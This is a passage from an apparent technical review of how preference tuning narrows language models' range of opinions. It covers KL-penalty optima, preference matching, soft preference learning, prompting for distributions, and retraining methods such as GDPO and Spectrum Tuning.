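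Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds for any KL penalty, which is too strong a claim. The penalty in effect subtracts β ln[p/π_ref] from an answer's reward, and this amount grows as the answer becomes more common. In the 60/40 example with a β of 0.1, the drift stops when A reaches 98.3%. At that point, the penalty on A exceeds the penalty on B by 0.1 × ln 57.7, or about 0.41, which is equal to A's advantage in reward. In the example with two equally good answers, the exact optimum is 57% A and 43% B, the same 4 to 3 ratio as in the reference model, and the bad answer has almost no probability.

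The exact optimum therefore gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can give, and it keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. But it can make an answer so rare that no user would see it. Elsewhere in their paper, Sinha and colleagues say more cautiously that the penalty opposes collapse and needs careful tuning, which fits the formula better.

Xiao and colleagues note that developers can stop training before it reaches the optimum, which leaves the model somewhere between the reference model and the target. In the 50/50 column of the table, a model training toward 98% passes through 60%. But they argue that early stopping can't remove the bias entirely, because the target is biased.

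Common software also doesn't optimize quite this objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses. A change in the model affects both the penalty on each sampled response and which responses the model samples, but the usual GRPO code accounts only for the first effect. This biases the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model, so according to the paper, training doesn't optimize the intended objective.

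In a comparison of four ways to include the penalty when training models on mathematics, only one gave an unbiased gradient. Of the others, the usual GRPO version trained stably, while two became unstable or failed. The tests measured correct answers, not opinions, but they suggest caution in applying the formula to real models. Some developers omit the penalty altogether, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.

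The formula also doesn't explain why evenly split preferences made models so certain in the opinion-mixture experiment by Liu and colleagues.

### Models that can't reach the optimum

The derivation assumes that the model can produce any set of probabilities, but a real network can't. The objective J(π) equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π*), so the best model the network can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

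This version of the divergence weights each answer by the *model's* probability, so the model pays nothing directly for an answer that it never gives. It pays heavily for giving answers that the target makes very unlikely. The reverse version, KL(π* ‖ π), weights each answer by the target's probability and is infinite if the model never gives an answer that the target includes. Researchers call the first version mode-seeking and the second mass-covering. (Confusingly, the mode-seeking version is also known as the reverse KL and the mass-covering one as the forward KL.)

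Suppose the target is the 40/30/20/10 mix, except that it gives 0.1% of its probability to nonsense. Suppose also that a limited model can do only one of two things. It can always answer A, or it can keep the right mix but write nonsense half the time. These are the divergences, with natural logarithms:

| | KL(model ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0.92 | infinite |
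| Right mix, half nonsense | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The standard objective favors the model that always answers A. Most users would too, since few want a chatbot that writes nonsense half the time. But this choice gains reliability by dropping three of the four views.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) presents a small example that can be calculated exactly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β approaches zero, the exact optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model. In theory, a very small β therefore removes errors while preserving the variety among correct answers.

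His test case uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained model is too simple to copy the filtered model, because it chooses the last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first.

With a β of 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the three sequences it could get right by repeating the previous token. The other six correct sequences, which make up about half of the filtered model's output, had almost disappeared. With a β of 0.1, 97% of the trained model's output was 000. At the smallest values of β, its total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although Dymetman found a model of the same simple type at a distance of only 0.37.

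Training the same simple model with the mass-covering divergence preserved much more of the variety, but the model was correct only about 39% of the time. The base model was correct 35% of the time, and the collapsed model was correct nearly always.

Dymetman also tried a model with enough capacity to represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when β was small, because the steep early gains from correctness pushed it towards a single answer. Starting instead from a model already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

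Dymetman calls his account of collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. His rewards also depend on whether an answer is correct, not whether people prefer it. The mechanism may carry over to opinions, since an essay that opens on one side of a debate needs to finish on the same side, much as the last token has to match the first. A model that always argues for one side avoids the risk of contradicting itself. But large language models can keep track of an argument, so nobody knows how much of their narrowing comes from limited capacity.

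He also reports that he and other researchers got more variety in reasoning tasks by replacing the standard divergence with ones closer to the mass-covering version, though accuracy fell somewhat. This wouldn't solve the other problem, according to Xiao and colleagues, who show that a whole family of alternative divergences still passes on the reference model's bias.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose *preference matching*, which changes the objective so that its optimum gives each answer the probability

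π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y')),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. With a reward gap of ln 1.5, this is 60/40, whatever the reference model does.

To find the right objective, they replace the KL penalty with an unknown term R(π) and work backwards. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) has the same value for every answer. The formula above means that r equals ln π plus a constant. Together, these conditions require R(π) + πR′(π) to equal −ln π plus a constant, and R(π) = −ln π satisfies this. The only other solutions add terms that don't change the optimum. The new objective is

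J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − Σ π(y) ln π(y),

which is the average reward plus the entropy of the model's answers. It is the standard objective with a β of 1 and the reference model removed.

The reference model also kept the text readable, so removing it can produce nonsense. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion two-token responses, and nearly all longer strings are meaningless. A reward model trained only on sensible answers can't be relied on to give nonsense a very low score, and the entropy term rewards the language model for spreading probability over it. After training with this objective, OPT's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Llama 2 7B's perplexity was 7.15, compared with 5.48 after standard RLHF, and some of its responses repeated a single word many times.

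The researchers therefore use the entropy term only for text whose probability under the reference model meets a threshold, and keep the ordinary KL penalty for everything else. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A 100-token response would almost never have a probability that high, so the threshold presumably applies to individual tokens, whereas the proof concerns whole responses.

They trained both models on HH-RLHF and measured the KL divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's over pairs of sampled responses. Zero would be a perfect match. These are the comparisons behind their headline improvements of 29% and 41%:

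| Model and method | Divergence from reward model | Length (tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, β = 1, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama 2 7B, β = 1, preference matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT 1.3B, β = 0.1, standard RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT 1.3B, β = 0.1, preference matching | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The two improvements come from different values of β. With the best threshold for each model and each β tested, the improvement ranges from 13% to 41%. The responses also became more than twice as long and somewhat harder to predict from context (higher perplexity). Entropy fell, even though the method rewards it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may push the model towards responses that the reference model already considers likely.

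The test therefore shows that the language model came closer to the reward model's preferences, but not that its answers became more varied. Nobody checked which opinions the answers expressed.

Preference matching makes a language model match the reward model, but this matches the raters exactly only if their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. In an example from the previous section, 55% of raters rank three answers A, balanced, B, and 45% rank them in the opposite order. The fitted scores are about 0.13, 0 and −0.13. Preference matching would turn these scores into probabilities of 38% for A, 33% for the balanced answer and 29% for B, although no rater ranks the balanced answer first.

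Sinha and colleagues propose another change, which divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so that common answers no longer gain probability faster than rare ones. The trained model then gives answers in proportion to their rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, its distribution was about nine times closer to the ideal than that of ordinary GRPO.

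The method needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores don't have. Scores of 0.41 and 0 would produce a 100/0 split, while scores of 10.41 and 10, which describe the same rater preferences, would produce about 51/49. For written answers, a developer would also need a way to decide when two responses count as the same answer.

### Soft preference learning

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into two parts. The penalty equals the cross-entropy between the model and the reference model minus the model's own entropy, H(π). The cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y), is low when the model gives answers that the reference model would be likely to give. Standard RLHF uses the same weight, β, for both parts. *Soft preference learning* gives the entropy its own weight, α:

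J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

The optimal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α). This is the standard solution when α equals β. A larger α weakens both the amplification and the reference model's influence.

The researchers also give a version of the DPO loss for preference pairs, which fits the raters' choices with α times the model's log odds minus β times the reference model's. In the 60/40 example with β fixed at 0.1, the best model answers A this often:

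| α | α/β | Reference model splits 50/50 | Reference gives A 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 1 | 98% | 94% |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 57% |

Slocum and colleagues call the ratio α/β a global temperature. Ordinary temperature adjusts each token's probabilities separately, so a high setting can introduce an unlikely token anywhere and spoil the rest of the response. A global temperature flattens the probabilities of whole responses, so the best responses stay the most likely. In their test, a model trained with standard DPO kept writing about a Dr. Amelia when asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor. Raising its ordinary temperature to 1.4 varied the stories but introduced non-words, while soft preference learning with a global temperature of 2 produced stories about different doctors in mostly readable text.

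For a broader test, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF, sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, and paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. In all nine pairings, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than standard DPO with a raised temperature. When they added other sampling methods to the comparison, soft preference learning was best in six of the nine.

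They also tested political opinions by having the models write 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response agreed or disagreed. The stances varied more with a global temperature of 2 than with standard DPO. An ordinary temperature of 1.4 produced about as much variation, but the text was less coherent. The researchers didn't compare the spread with any population's answers. It probably wouldn't match, because even at a global temperature of 2, a 60% majority still gets 79% or 88% of the answers in the table above.

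Truly proportional answers need an α of 1, but output quality falls before that point. Slocum and colleagues found the best results between the standard setting and the proportional one. They measured the cost most clearly on mathematics problems, with another version of Mistral trained on UltraFeedback:

| Problems | Attempts allowed | Standard DPO | Global temperature 1.1 | Global temperature 1.2 |
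|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| GSM8K, medium | 1 | 9.0% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, easy | 1 | 22.5% | 18.0% | 15.1% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

Even a small change in temperature leaves someone who asks an easy question once noticeably worse off. Variety helps on hard problems if the model gets many attempts and something can pick out the right one. Contested questions have no such check, so this benefit doesn't carry over to them, although users may value variety for its own sake.

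On multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, a higher global temperature made the models better calibrated with little loss of accuracy. Calibration was worse after DPO than after SFT, and best after soft preference learning.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that quality drops at high α because much of the disagreement in preference data is random error. Raters of HH-RLHF disagree about 37% of the time, and other researchers attribute much of this to noise. If so, amplifying the majority cancels out mistakes, as a vote would. But a 37% minority on a question about taxes may hold a different opinion, and the same α applies to errors and opinions alike. Xiao and colleagues likewise want preference matching only on questions without a single correct answer, but neither method includes a way to identify those questions.

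## What prompting can recover

A tuned model may give a narrow range of answers because training erased the others or because the usual prompts don't bring them out. If a different prompt brings the missing answers back, training didn't erase them. Prompting is also the only remedy for people who can't retrain a model, which includes nearly all chatbot users.

### Following stated proportions

The simplest test tells the model which proportions to produce, so knowledge of public opinion doesn't matter. Jang and colleagues, whose GPT-4o example appeared in the first section, ran this test on base and tuned versions of three open models. There were five targets: five equally likely digits, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven splits over five options. Each model answered 200 times per target, with one answer per call. The table gives the average total variation distance from the targets:

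| Model | Published tuning method | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | includes RLHF | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | SFT, no RLHF | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | several stages, including DPO | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that ignored the proportions and chose evenly among the options would average 0.18, and a model that always gave the most common answer would average 0.54. The base models did no better than the first, and the tuned Qwen model did exactly as badly as the second. As in the opinion surveys, tuning clearly removed spread, but there is little sign that the base models could follow the instruction. Tuning helped in one case, where the tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70/30 split and its base version missed it by 0.15.

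The researchers then measured the distance at each stage of OLMo 2's training. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after verifiable-reward RL. SFT and DPO added almost the same amount (0.085 and 0.090), whereas in Olmo 3 SFT caused most of the narrowing on contested questions. Each stage started from the previous stage's model, so these figures don't measure the effect of applying DPO directly to the base model. Further pretraining, mainly on code, did not increase the distance in Qwen 2.5, which scored 0.168 afterward, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

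In another experiment, Jang and colleagues varied the strength of the tuning. They subtracted the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the tuned model's to get the change that tuning made, then added a multiple of that change to the base model's weights. A multiple of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning.

| Fraction of the change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
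|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen 2.5, base to fully tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance grew with the size of the change, and so did the probability of the most likely answer, which rose from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen. In the first comparison, the base models saw three worked examples and the tuned models saw none. This experiment corrected that by giving every version the same prompt, including the examples. The tuned Qwen model then scored 0.459 instead of 0.540, so the prompt format explains some of the original gap, but most of it remains.

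### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues next tried ten prompts on GPT-4o, with the same five targets. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, and two asked for the whole distribution at once:

| Prompt | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's past answers, with the target | 0.47 |
| Apology from the user for unclear instructions, with the target | 0.48 |
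| Report of past answers, written about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Warning about the habit of repeating one answer | 0.52 |
| Twenty sample answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Instruction to simulate a random draw silently, step by step | 0.43 |
| Written procedure for drawing at random | 0.48 |
| **List of 20 answers in one call** | **0.03** |
| **Percentage for each option in one call** | **0.03** |

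(With the last prompt, ordinary software drew 200 answers from the percentages.)

In the written procedure, the model gives each option a range, such as 0 to 0.7 for A and 0.7 to 1 for B, then picks a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the option whose range contains it. This requires a random number, but GPT-4o's numbers weren't random. On the 70/30 target they all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. GPT-4o also didn't reliably follow the number it picked. On the uneven five-option target, its answer matched its own number only 20% of the time. Its numbers were skewed even without a target. When asked for a random whole number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

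A list avoids the problem because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. In separate calls, it starts from the same text and so the same probabilities every time, even if it has already answered A 50 times. The average distance on four of the targets was 0.46 with one answer per list, 0.15 with two and 0.09 with five.

The lists aren't random draws, however. Ten separate lists for the same target put the answers in nearly the same order, and the coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. A list like this describes the distribution in a different format. It is accurate as a whole, but someone who took only the first answer from each list would again get nearly the same answer every time.

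Five other tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. Their lists were never more than 0.05 from the target, while their single answers missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests. GPT-5.4's single answers came closest, missing the target by 0.29 on average.

All of these prompts contained the proportions, so the two that succeeded only required the model to repeat what it had read. Their success shows that a tuned model can still express a spread of answers. To find out whether it has accurate information about people's opinions, researchers have to leave the proportions out of the prompt.

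### Why a higher temperature fails

Raising the temperature seems like the obvious way to get more varied answers. A language model gives each token a score called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is its logit and T is the temperature. The odds of the most likely token against the second most likely are therefore e^(gap/T), where gap is the difference between their logits.

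For the 70/30 target, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 between the log-probabilities of A and B in GPT-4o. This makes the odds of A over B about 2.5 million to 1 at a temperature of 1, and about 1,600 to 1 at 2, the highest temperature that OpenAI allows. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, which would also make a huge number of unrelated tokens fairly likely. Stating the proportions in the prompt widened the gap from 6.50 to 14.75.

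Raising the temperature helps only slightly on real survey questions. On 13 Pew questions, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the distance between GPT-4o's simulated public and the real public from 0.479 to 0.463.

Raising the temperature can also do harm. Lee and Wang compared the correlation between two questionnaires among simulated respondents with the correlation among real people. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average error in the correlation rose from 0.254 at the model's default temperature of 0.8 to 0.363 at 1.2. The other two models also got worse as the temperature rose.

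Including a real person's answers to a personality test in the prompt worked much better. It raised the average entropy of Llama's answers to the six-item questionnaire described in the section on survey answers from 1.24 to 2.01 bits, close to the 2.20 bits of real respondents. The answers varied about as much as people's do, but they often didn't fit the person being simulated. Across the three models, the simulated scores had an average correlation of only 0.15 to 0.21 with the real scores of the people whose answers were in the prompts.

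### Estimating public opinion

Jang and colleagues tested two ways of using GPT-4o to predict how Americans answered 100 Pew questions, each with a five-point scale. In the first, standard silicon sampling, they described 100 people by race, sex, age, education, income and party, asked GPT-4o to answer once as each person, and counted the answers. In the second, they asked GPT-4o in a single request for the percentage of the public that would choose each option.

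The simulated people's answers were 0.46 away from the real results, while the percentages GPT-4o described were 0.22 away. Basing the simulated people on the actual respondents to each question didn't help (0.48). Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were closer to the real results than the simulations were (0.34 versus 0.49).

The researchers also tested 100 combinations of simulated person and question, running each one 50 times. In 57 of them, the answer never changed. A real person would probably repeat their answer too, but each description fits many real people who disagree with each other, and GPT-4o gives most of them the same opinion.

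Some simulations need an answer from each person rather than a single set of percentages. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Nearly all of the improvement came from varying the order and the wording, while varying spacing and punctuation did very little.

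Some of this gain could come from noise, because shuffling the options pushes many models towards an even spread of answers, which is often closer to the public's than a single answer. But noise would also blur the differences between groups. Here the correlation between the simulated and real differences between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, so at least part of the added variety was informative.

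An earlier study found the same gap with other models and questions, which strengthens the case for descriptions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto asked five models to predict the answers of specific groups, such as Republicans or people in a particular country. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. Every prompt named the group, and some also included the group's real results on five similar questions.

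The researchers collected each prediction in three ways. They read the probabilities of the option letters, had the model write a sequence of 30 answers, or had it state percentages. They also tried adjusting the letter probabilities with a temperature, which avoids the problem of irrelevant tokens because it affects only the options. These are the average distances from the groups' real answers:

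| Model | Letter probabilities | Adjusted with a temperature | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

An even spread over the options scored 0.363. The unadjusted letter probabilities did worse for all three models that have them. This suggests that surveys based on these probabilities, including several in this report, underestimate what tuned models can convey about public opinion. All of the stated percentages did better than the even spread, so they contain real information. The sequences fall in between, partly because 30 answers make a small sample. Even 30 random draws from a group's true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

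The adjusted probabilities show that temperature can help when it applies only to the options. It halved GPT-4's distance but barely improved Llama 3's. It can't change the ranking of the options, so if the model's most likely answer is wrong, that answer remains the most likely at any temperature.

Meister and colleagues don't think the percentages models state are good enough to replace surveys. The best models did only slightly better than the human guessers described in the first section, and people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think. Models also relied on stereotypes. When told to answer as Democrats, they gave, on average, a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a book, while only 12% of real Democrats chose that answer. Including the group's real answers to similar questions in the prompt reduced this error considerably.

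### Lists of ideas

Jokes, stories and lists of policy proposals have no fixed set of options, so a user can't ask a model what percentage belongs to each option. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompt the model to write several answers in one response and give a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." The user can read all five, or a program can pick one according to the probabilities. Asking only for answers below a certain probability produces more unusual ones.

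The researchers trace the loss of variety partly to *typicality bias*, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. This would be a taste that raters share whatever their opinions. The researchers model the reward for an answer as its true quality plus a bonus for being typical, α ln π_ref(y). Putting this into the formula for the best model from the section on optimization gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β).

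The bonus raises the reference model's odds between two equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β. If α is half of β, odds of 3 to 1 become about 5 to 1. Without the bonus, they would stay at 3 to 1.

Among 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the more typical answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. The estimated α for this bias was 0.57 when typicality was measured with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another large base model.

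This is good evidence that raters prefer typical answers, but that preference may not be a bias. Typical answers may be easier to follow, and so more helpful. The estimate also uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula.

The prompt can work whether or not this theory is right. In creative writing, it produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from separate requests, and people rated them 25.7% higher. The paper reports that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. If that holds up, users can still get most of the lost variety in creative writing by asking for it.

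Verbalized sampling may help mainly because it puts many answers in a single response, rather than because it asks for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for many answers did about as well or better. With up to 100 answers per question, the plain request reached a coverage of 92.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o, while the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling* reached 89.3% and 77.6%. Adding probabilities to the plain request raised Llama's coverage to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's to 87.2%. On Pew questions, Jang and colleagues also found no significant difference between verbalized sampling and their own request for percentages (0.23 and 0.22), which also puts all the answers in a single response.

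Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting raises diversity, so the general effect seems solid. But variety in jokes or metaphors isn't variety in opinions, and five essays on immigration could all make the same case. The closest evidence on values comes from the Community Alignment project described earlier, where sets of answers covered traditional values far more often when the prompt asked for diverse values. On contested questions, it probably helps to say what kind of variety you want.

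### What users are told

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu object that a model may describe a population's opinions well and still answer differently itself. They gave World Values Survey questions to three tuned models with 32 to 72 billion parameters and had them respond as a typical person from each of 66 countries and regions. They then compared the percentages each model stated with the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. The most likely answer differed between the two measures on 37% of the questions.

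The figure somewhat overstates the conflict because it counts near-ties as disagreements. For example, if a model estimates that 31% of people would choose A and 30% would choose B, but answers B itself, that counts as a disagreement even though the two estimates are nearly equal.

Such near-ties are likely because the models' stated percentages are spread too evenly. The public's answers had an average normalized entropy of 0.77, where 1 is an even spread, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' letter probabilities. The two methods identified the public's most common answer about equally well, so the main advantage of stated percentages is their more realistic spread.

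The evenness of the descriptions helps explain Mongolia's second place, mentioned in the first section. OLMo's description scored 0.888 out of 1 for its match with Mongolia, compared with 0.863 for an even spread. For the United States, it scored 0.892, well above the 0.800 for an even spread. OLMo clearly has information about American opinion, but its score for Mongolia is hardly better than a guess.

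Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose a weighted average of the stated percentages and the letter probabilities, with weights chosen so that the result usually has the same top answer as the letter probabilities. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the average matched that top answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages. However, its distance from the public was 0.338, compared with 0.288 for the stated percentages, so it is a worse estimate of public opinion. It also leaves the model's actual answers unchanged. It is useful as a warning that evaluators should report how a model answers as well as how it describes other people's answers.

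This matters most for ordinary replies, because someone who asks a chatbot whether their country should admit more immigrants doesn't usually ask for percentages or five different answers. None of the eight prompts for a single answer brought GPT-4o close to the target proportions, and turning off reasoning in Olmo 3 restored almost none of the lost range of views on contested questions.

A user can still ask for the main positions and roughly how many people hold each one, and a developer could put the same request in the chatbot's standing instructions. That would aim for Overton pluralism within one reply, so the model wouldn't need to answer at random. The survey results suggest that a tuned model can supply rough percentages for a population that pollsters have studied often, though it will tend to make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. They don't show whether the model would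 explain each position in a way its supporters would accept, because choosing an option or stating a percentage requires no argument. Meister and colleagues also note that models can express different opinions in open-ended text than in multiple-choice answers.

Users may already see more variety than these experiments suggest, because they word their questions differently. Jang and colleagues put five open-ended survey questions, such as what the most important problem is, to four tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they drew one of ten paraphrases for each call instead of repeating the same wording, the entropy of the answers rose by an average of 1.4 bits, equivalent to about 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Changes in spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Two people with the same question could therefore get different answers depending on how they phrased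 it, and neither would learn that the other answer existed.

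## Retraining for a wider range of answers

Prompting for several views only helps when someone thinks to do it. A developer could instead retrain the model to express a wider range of views by default. Preference matching and soft preference learning, described earlier, change the training objective, and pairwise-calibrated rewards replace one reward model with several. The methods in this section mostly use standard training algorithms but change the examples, the target percentages or the reward.

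### Teaching a model survey percentages

Survey results are the obvious training data for a model meant to give each opinion as often as the public does. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) built such data from GlobalOpinionQA for the United States (469 questions), Pakistan (219) and South Africa (162). GPT-3.5 reworded each question in various styles and wrote a response supporting each answer option. The researchers then trained models to write a stance first, such as "very bad job", followed by a response that argues for it. Each stance appears in a country's training data in the same proportion as survey respondents there chose it.

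SFT on these data is the simplest form of survey fine-tuning, and it worked fairly well. With five worked examples in its prompt, the 2.8-billion-parameter base model Pythia had an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.477 from American answers. After SFT the distance was 0.122.

DPO then undid much of this gain. The researchers paired a response expressing a stance that people held with one expressing another stance, chosen at random. They tracked the *margin* of each pair, which is β times the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. Margins grew for responses expressing the most common stance, but were negative and kept falling for those expressing the least common one.

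This follows from the formula in the section on optimization. On one question, 56% of people said that the European Union was doing a somewhat good job on climate change, and 8% said a very bad job. Pairs that prefer "somewhat good" to "very bad" therefore outnumber the reverse by seven to one. DPO's loss is lowest when the margin for the minority's pairs is −ln 7, or about −1.9, so a model that fits the preferences correctly has a negative margin on those pairs. The harm comes from a small β. At β = 0.1, the minority stance's odds against the majority's fall by a factor of about 280 million.

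Yao and colleagues propose *group distributional preference optimization* (GDPO), which separates the choice of a stance from the writing of the response. One part of the loss moves the model's probabilities for the stances towards the survey percentages, using a KL divergence and ordinary log loss. The other part is DPO with the stance already fixed. Once the stance is "very bad job", the response that argues for it is always the preferred one, so people with different opinions no longer pull the model in opposite directions. These are Pythia's distances from each country's answers:

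| Country | Base, five examples | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.477 | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.480 | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.499 | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

The researchers found that the DPO part of the loss alone did not bring the stances closer to the survey, so the improvement came from the part that fits the percentages. GDPO also came closest to the real distribution on Amazon movie reviews, where a star rating takes the place of the stance.

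The test dialogues come from the same pool of survey questions as the training dialogues, so some may only reword questions the model has already seen. A model can do well on those by memorising percentages. In the opinion-mixture experiment by Liu and colleagues, training on some questions changed models' answers to other questions much less than their answers to the trained questions, which suggests the gain would be smaller on new topics.

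The text also doesn't always match the stance the model has chosen. GPT-4o classified 58% of responses from the American version of Pythia as matching, compared with 47% after SFT. The model could therefore choose stances in the right proportions and still show readers the wrong range of views. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group and a stance label for every response. Surveys and star ratings supply such labels, but ordinary preference datasets don't, so Yao and colleagues suggest inferring them with stance-detection software.

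### Learning from many kinds of variation

A model trained on one survey may learn only that survey. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, assembled a much broader collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Some tasks involve differences between people, such as their opinions or which chatbot responses they prefer. Others involve interchangeable texts, such as poems in a given format, or draws from a random distribution.

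Each training sequence starts with a description of a task, followed by a series of outputs in random order. For a survey, these might be one person's answers to successive questions. Training is SFT on a base model, with the log loss counted only on the outputs.

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description to go on, so its loss is lowest if its probabilities match the distribution of real outputs. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones to infer what this person or process is like. The training therefore rewards a wide spread when the model has little information and a narrower one when it has more. The researchers make only one pass through the data, because low loss corresponds to accurate probabilities only if the model has not overfitted the examples.

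They trained 8- to 14-billion-parameter base models from three families and compared them with the developers' own base and tuned versions. One test used GlobalOpinionQA, which they had kept out of the training data. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and people's answers. (These figures omit the square root, so they can't be compared with the distances in the previous table.)

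| Model | Base | Developer's tuned version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven held-out datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Sorensen and colleagues believe it is the first method to improve on base models at matching distributions in new datasets. But the gains are small, and the results don't include the score that an even spread across the answers would get, so they don't show how much of each match reflects knowledge of people's opinions.

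Spectrum Tuning also raised the share of probability that models put on the valid options, a more practical gain that the rescaling of probabilities hides. The base models put only about half of their probability on these options, so roughly half of their sampled answers would be unusable. After Spectrum Tuning, the share was above 90%, close to that of the developers' tuned models.

The researchers also tested how well models adapt to one person. They showed each model some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and measured the log loss on the next answer. For Gemma, the loss was 1.50 for the base model, 4.10 for the tuned version and 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 22%, 2% and 26% for the answer the person gave. The models' top guesses were right between 40% and 43% of the time, so the tuned version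 was about as accurate as the others but far more overconfident.

Across all the held-out multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons. On free text, such as written opinions or questions, it tied with the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and did worse in one. For written answers, it mostly preserves what the base model could already do.

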